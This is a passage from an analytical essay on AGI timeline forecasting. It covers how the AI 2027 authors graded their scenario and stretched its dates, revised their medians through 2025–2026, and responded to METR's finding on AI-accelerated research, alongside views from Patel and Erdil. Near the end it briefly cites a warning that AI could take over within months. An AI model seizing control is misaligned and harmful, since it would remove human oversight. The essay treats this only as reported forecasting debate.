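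Defenders can also point out that the leaders have staked their reputations and enormous sums on rapid progress. Altman has committed OpenAI to spending far beyond its revenue, and a long delay could be ruinous. But the leaders may have risked less than their forecasts suggest. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought compute for the fastest growth he thought possible and the revenue came even a year late. The company therefore bought less. Data centres can also pay for themselves without AGI if enough customers want existing models. Heavy spending shows that a leader expects demand for AI to grow quickly, but people with much longer timelines, such as Erdil, expect that too.

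## How the AI 2027 authors and others changed their forecasts

None of the company leaders said what to conclude if a date they predicted turned out to be wrong. The AI 2027 authors publish new forecasts every few months and usually explain what changed, so readers can check whether the authors had said beforehand that such evidence would change their forecasts.

### Grading the scenario

In a footnote to their February 2026 grading of AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo explain how they use the scenario as a timetable. They write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

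A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, AI 2027 predicted that a company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so by this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about compute. To stop compute from dominating the result, they averaged by category and got 58% to 66%, which they summarised as about 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

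The time horizon result depended on which projection the authors compared it with. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the speed shown in a graph they shared in 2025, but that graph contained an error. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the speed expected from a central trajectory in their April 2025 model. The second comparison may well be the right one, but the authors chose it after the results were in.

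In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Progress had sped up, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by then, but the actual best was 74.5%.

The authors concede that several other predictions were wrong. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the authors put the lead at no more than two months. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the predicted level of security. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest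 error, though they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey to measure it.

The speed-up of programmers from AI was also far behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project said in a comment that its starting estimate was too high because METR's slowdown trial had not come out when the group wrote the scenario. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Measured against the original numbers, the first nine months brought almost no gain, although the group believes the actual speed-up grew significantly.

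Some predictions were too vague to grade strictly. AI 2027 said that companies would update their models "frequently", and one reader pointed out that this could mean every day or every few months.

### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the authors divide the time the scenario allowed by the pace. Their August post states that at 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027. A footnote gives the formula:

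(2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 + 2025.25 ≈ 2027.58

The formula starts from 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. It puts the scenario's AC at the start of 2027, 21 months later. Dividing 21 months by 0.75 gives 28 months, which end on 1 August 2027, slightly later than "mid-2027" suggests.

The larger question is why the formula uses January, since in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had compared time horizons with a trajectory that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Using March instead would add two months before the stretch and almost three after it.

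| Pace | If the scenario's date is January 2027 | If it is March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |

The authors could defend the January column by arguing that an AC is a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder and should come a little sooner. But they have interpreted the 65% figure inconsistently. In February they took it to mean that the rapid final phase would begin in late 2027, which fits the January column. In April they took it to mean an AC in 2028, which fits the March column.

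Simply stretching the timeline also assumes a constant pace. In February the authors expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Accounting for this moved the start of the final phase from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August formula omits this adjustment. A similar delay of about half a year would push the 75% date into early 2028.

Kokotajlo moved his AC date only one month earlier because of the stretch. He put more weight on its rough agreement with his other methods. That agreement is less impressive because small choices about the starting date, the pace and the expected slowdown can move the result by half a year or more.

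The second half of the third step matters most for refutation. Events that go in a different direction should count against the scenario itself, but the authors set no threshold for this. As long as they judge that events are on track, the formula produces a date for any pace above zero. A pace of 20% gives January 2034.

### The record of medians

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its two lead forecasters' medians for AGI, meaning TED-AI. The table covers that history from 2025 and adds the group's later updates. The last column gives an assessment of whether the forecaster had named the evidence beforehand.

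| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Main reason stated | Named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | From 2027 to 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work | No |
| July 2025 | Lifland | From 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the forecasting model, and METR's slowdown trial | No |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | To the end of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly shared | Partly |
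| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | To about 2030 | Events were moving more slowly than in AI 2027 | Partly |
| November 2025 | Lifland | To 2035 | Early results from a new forecasting model | No |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | To December 2030 | The new model | No |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents | Partly |
| August 2026 | Both | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue | Partly |
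| November 2026 | All the authors | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's inquiry at Anthropic | Partly |

"Partly" means the forecaster had named the kind of evidence that would change the forecast, but not the specific result. For example, in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch that year, including time horizons, revenue, and studies of how much AI speeds up research. All the shortening of timelines in 2026 came at least partly from items on that list. They also warned that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the final phase would begin in 2027.

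Several of the changes in 2025 came from rebuilding or correcting a model, not from events in the world. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but denied that these made the model bad. Forecasters can hardly name such mistakes in advance, but they can publish the old model's result alongside the new one so that readers can see how much of a change came from new evidence.

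The AC medians are separate from the AGI medians. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Before those changes, Kokotajlo expected AGI about a year after an AC, and Lifland expected it about three years after.

The delays of 2025 were small compared with the changes of earlier years. The group infers from an old forecast that Kokotajlo's median for AGI in 2018 was around 2070. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it to 2050 in 2022 after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He no longer remembers why he moved it from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

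### GPT-5 as a test

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 was only moderately better than OpenAI's existing models. Sceptics argued that this showed scaling was running out. The commenter who replied to tdo argued more narrowly that GPT-5's time horizon was strong evidence against time horizons doubling ever faster.

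Some advocates of short timelines replied that GPT-5 was on the existing trend, which was still fast enough to lead to very capable AI within several years. Greenblatt took roughly this view, but accepted that the result made the fastest scenarios less likely.

The other reply was that GPT-5 did not test larger models. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that outsiders generally believe OpenAI built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the same base model, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. If so, GPT-5 could not show that making models larger had stopped helping. But this reply is a better defense of the scaling hypothesis than of a forecast date, because anyone who had expected much larger models by 2025 still had to explain why OpenAI had not released one.

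The two sides were partly arguing about different hypotheses. Suppose someone gave a 30% probability to very fast progress, 50% to the existing trend and 20% to a stall. Suppose they also thought a result like GPT-5 had a 10% chance under very fast progress, 60% under the trend and 20% under a stall. After the release, their probabilities for the three hypotheses should be about 8%, 81% and 11%, so the result counts against both very fast progress and a stall.

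Kokotajlo had said in the spring that he would wait for the summer's results, and in August he moved his AGI median from 2028 to the end of 2029. He still expected AGI soon but thought it less likely within the next two years. He had not said beforehand how good GPT-5 needed to be, so nobody could check whether he should have moved his median by a year and a half.

Later evidence went against the sceptics who had read GPT-5 as the end of progress. By March 2026, METR estimated the best 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, several times its figure for GPT-5 even after that figure was revised upward. The sceptics were right that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, as the company's own loss figures later confirmed, but wrong to assume that abilities would stall too.

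### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, newspapers reported on the group's new model. The Guardian said in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project published a correction listing three kinds of error. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared the old modal year with a newer figure close to a median. Some attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that the group's website had produced with Lifland's settings.

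The size of the delay depends on which forecasts are compared. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved back one year, from 2027 to 2028. His median moved back about two and a half years, from about mid-2028 to December 2030. A reader of the AI Futures Project's model announcement saw a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that it had lowered their trust in the forecasters.

The group was right to object to comparing its old modes with its new medians, and it admitted that it had not reported its old medians or new modes prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. But Kokotajlo's median still moved substantially, from a little over three years away in April 2025 to almost five years away nine months later.

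The most likely year in a forecast can also move in the opposite direction from the forecast as a whole. In August 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Yet his overall forecast had become slightly shorter. When two adjacent years are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one is more likely.

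### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The April update reversed much of the previous year's shift toward later dates. In it, the AI Futures Project also came close to saying explicitly that it would doubt an AC by 2029 if nobody at the AI companies expected one by then.

The logic is sound, but knowing that some researchers do expect an AC by 2029 should count for very little. Suppose the chance that no employee expects one by then is 0.1% if short timelines are right and 1% if they are wrong. Finding no such employee would cut a 60% probability of short timelines to 13%. Finding at least one, which is almost certain either way, would raise it only to 60.2%. The group would have learned much more from a condition about the share of researchers who expect an AC, such as below 20%.

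By August, the group had mainly become more confident. Lifland still set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and he was glad he had done so in 2025. His median forecast for a superhuman coder that year was 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he now thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

Lifland and his colleagues shortened their forecasts between August and November. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, they forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

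The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7x by November. They estimated that actual progress was now five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure.

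To revise the forecast, they kept only the simulated futures in which the acceleration had reached 1.7x on time. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. But these futures had a probability of less than 4% in the model, so they are extreme cases and are likely to be extreme in other ways too. When they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May, the dates were later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

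The authors had promised to watch this kind of evidence, and they reacted quickly when it surprised them. They also admitted that their model had been wrong and began looking for the cause. But the change in their forecasts is based largely on one inquiry at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anything from 1.3x to 3x. In August, AI's contribution to research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Its move to five months ahead is probably due in part to a change in how people measured it.

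Anthropic had named a threshold beforehand, though for its safety policy and not for a forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy in force since July defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress of at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already had.

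Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised, and that full automation was nearer and approaching faster. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many such changes, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

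### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel had long been more cautious about short timelines than most of the people he interviewed. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he named the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. A human employee becomes useful over months by learning from mistakes and picking up context, while a language model starts each session without that experience. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

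He later made the related point that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes this remark.

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

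The obstacle he had named was learning from months in an office, which a mathematical proof doesn't demonstrate, however impressive it is. A computer can also check a proof in a way that it cannot check most office work. The evidence was still incomplete by his own earlier tests, because his forecast about taxes had more than a year to run.

Patel's change can still be reasonable. If AI can make rapid progress in mathematics without learning as people do, it may be able to do much of AI research the same way, since many AI experiments also produce measurable results. Automated researchers might then solve continual learning themselves. On this argument, the lack of continual learning is still a real obstacle, but it no longer determines when AGI arrives. Patel's case shows a limit of refutation conditions, because a forecaster can name the right obstacle and fail to foresee a way around it.

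Ege Erdil kept a much longer forecast. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. His forecast has also shortened. In 2025 his median for AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, while his latest median for full automation, which may be a harder milestone, is only about 14 years away.

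Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The median forecast was close on several tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%.

Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil to how they interpret benchmark scores. Both could expect the same score but draw different conclusions about AGI from it, so neither would have to change his timeline when the score came in. A test that could distinguish between their views would have to measure something like the share of real research or office work that companies hand over to AI.

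### Whether a sliding forecast can be wrong

The AI 2027 authors lengthened their timelines when progress was slow in 2025 and shortened them when it was fast in 2026. A critic can fairly ask what would show them to be wrong. The reader who complained about the four-year delay also asked whether anyone could test the new model before an AC arrived or 2031 ended. This reader wanted named forecasters to make bold bets on small milestones.

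The model's complexity adds to the worry. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, against 8 in the simpler one. Complex models can be more accurate, but they are more sensitive to their assumptions and more likely to fit past data by accident. With 33 parameters to adjust, an author can usually find values that fit a year of slower progress than forecast.

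The forecasts also depend on judgement, which no observation can refute unless the forecaster says what they expect to see. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked Lifland why his AC date was later than Kokotajlo's, he said that, apart from the model's settings, the biggest cause was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer.

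The reply is that probabilistic forecasts should change gradually. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a certain date has not committed to either outcome, and should adjust the estimate a little with each piece of evidence. Waiting until the deadline to update would mean ignoring everything learned before then. Forecasters should also be unable to predict the direction of their next change, since any change they can predict should already be in the forecast. Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, which is more reassuring in this respect than a long series of delays would have been.

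A median forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if nothing surprising happens. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each month if it has not already arrived. The median then stays the same distance ahead, so nine months without AGI move it nine months later. Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Under this assumption, the passage of time accounts for at most about nine months of that, and evidence and changes to the model must account for the rest.

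Gradual revision is therefore legitimate, but it does not show that a forecast is any good. To judge that, someone has to score the old forecasts, which remain on record after forecasters revise them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If there is no TED-AI by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's 23% from August 2026 scores 0.05, while a probability of 50%, the middle of the group's range in November, scores 0.25. If TED-AI arrives by then, the August forecast scores 0.59 and the November one still scores 0.25.

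Scoring of this kind would show whether the November change improved the forecast or was an overreaction. It would also test Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. His AGI median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, so the date by which he gave AGI even odds is about to arrive. A single miss at even odds proves little, and the forecasts he repeated over those two years are too similar to count as separate tests. Scores become informative only over many different questions, so the reader was right to ask for small milestones.

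The criticism remains strongest against the scenario method. A probability forecast can score badly, but when the authors stretch a scenario to fit slower progress, only its dates change. They could fix this by naming a pace, such as 40% of the scenario's predicted pace over two years, below which they would call the scenario wrong.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, government action to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. The group decided that a forecast of what is technically possible would be more informative than one that also depended on guesses about politics.

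The change makes the forecast clearer but harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will slow development, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't. The overall probability is 42%. Switching to a forecast that assumes no slowdown raises the published figure to 50%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The authors had not all made the same assumption before, so this effect could differ between them.

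It also gives forecasters a new way to explain a missed date. If a government halts large training runs in 2027, no one can say when AGI would have arrived otherwise, so the forecast can't be confirmed or refuted. Smaller delays are harder to classify, because companies already spend time on safety tests and wait for permits and chips. After a miss, a defender of the forecast could blame almost any of these, much as Kaplan would first suspect a botched training run.

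In November, Lifland and colleagues also called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantially slower pace, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. If they succeed, a year without AGI will be weak evidence about whether their forecast was right.

Forecasters could keep most of the test by deciding in advance which delays count. A forecaster might accept only a legal limit on training or a public decision by a leading company to stop, and name an outsider to estimate how many months of delay it caused. If the estimate was six months, a deadline at the end of 2027 would move to mid-2028 and no further. Measures of speed-up and task length taken before the slowdown would still count in full.
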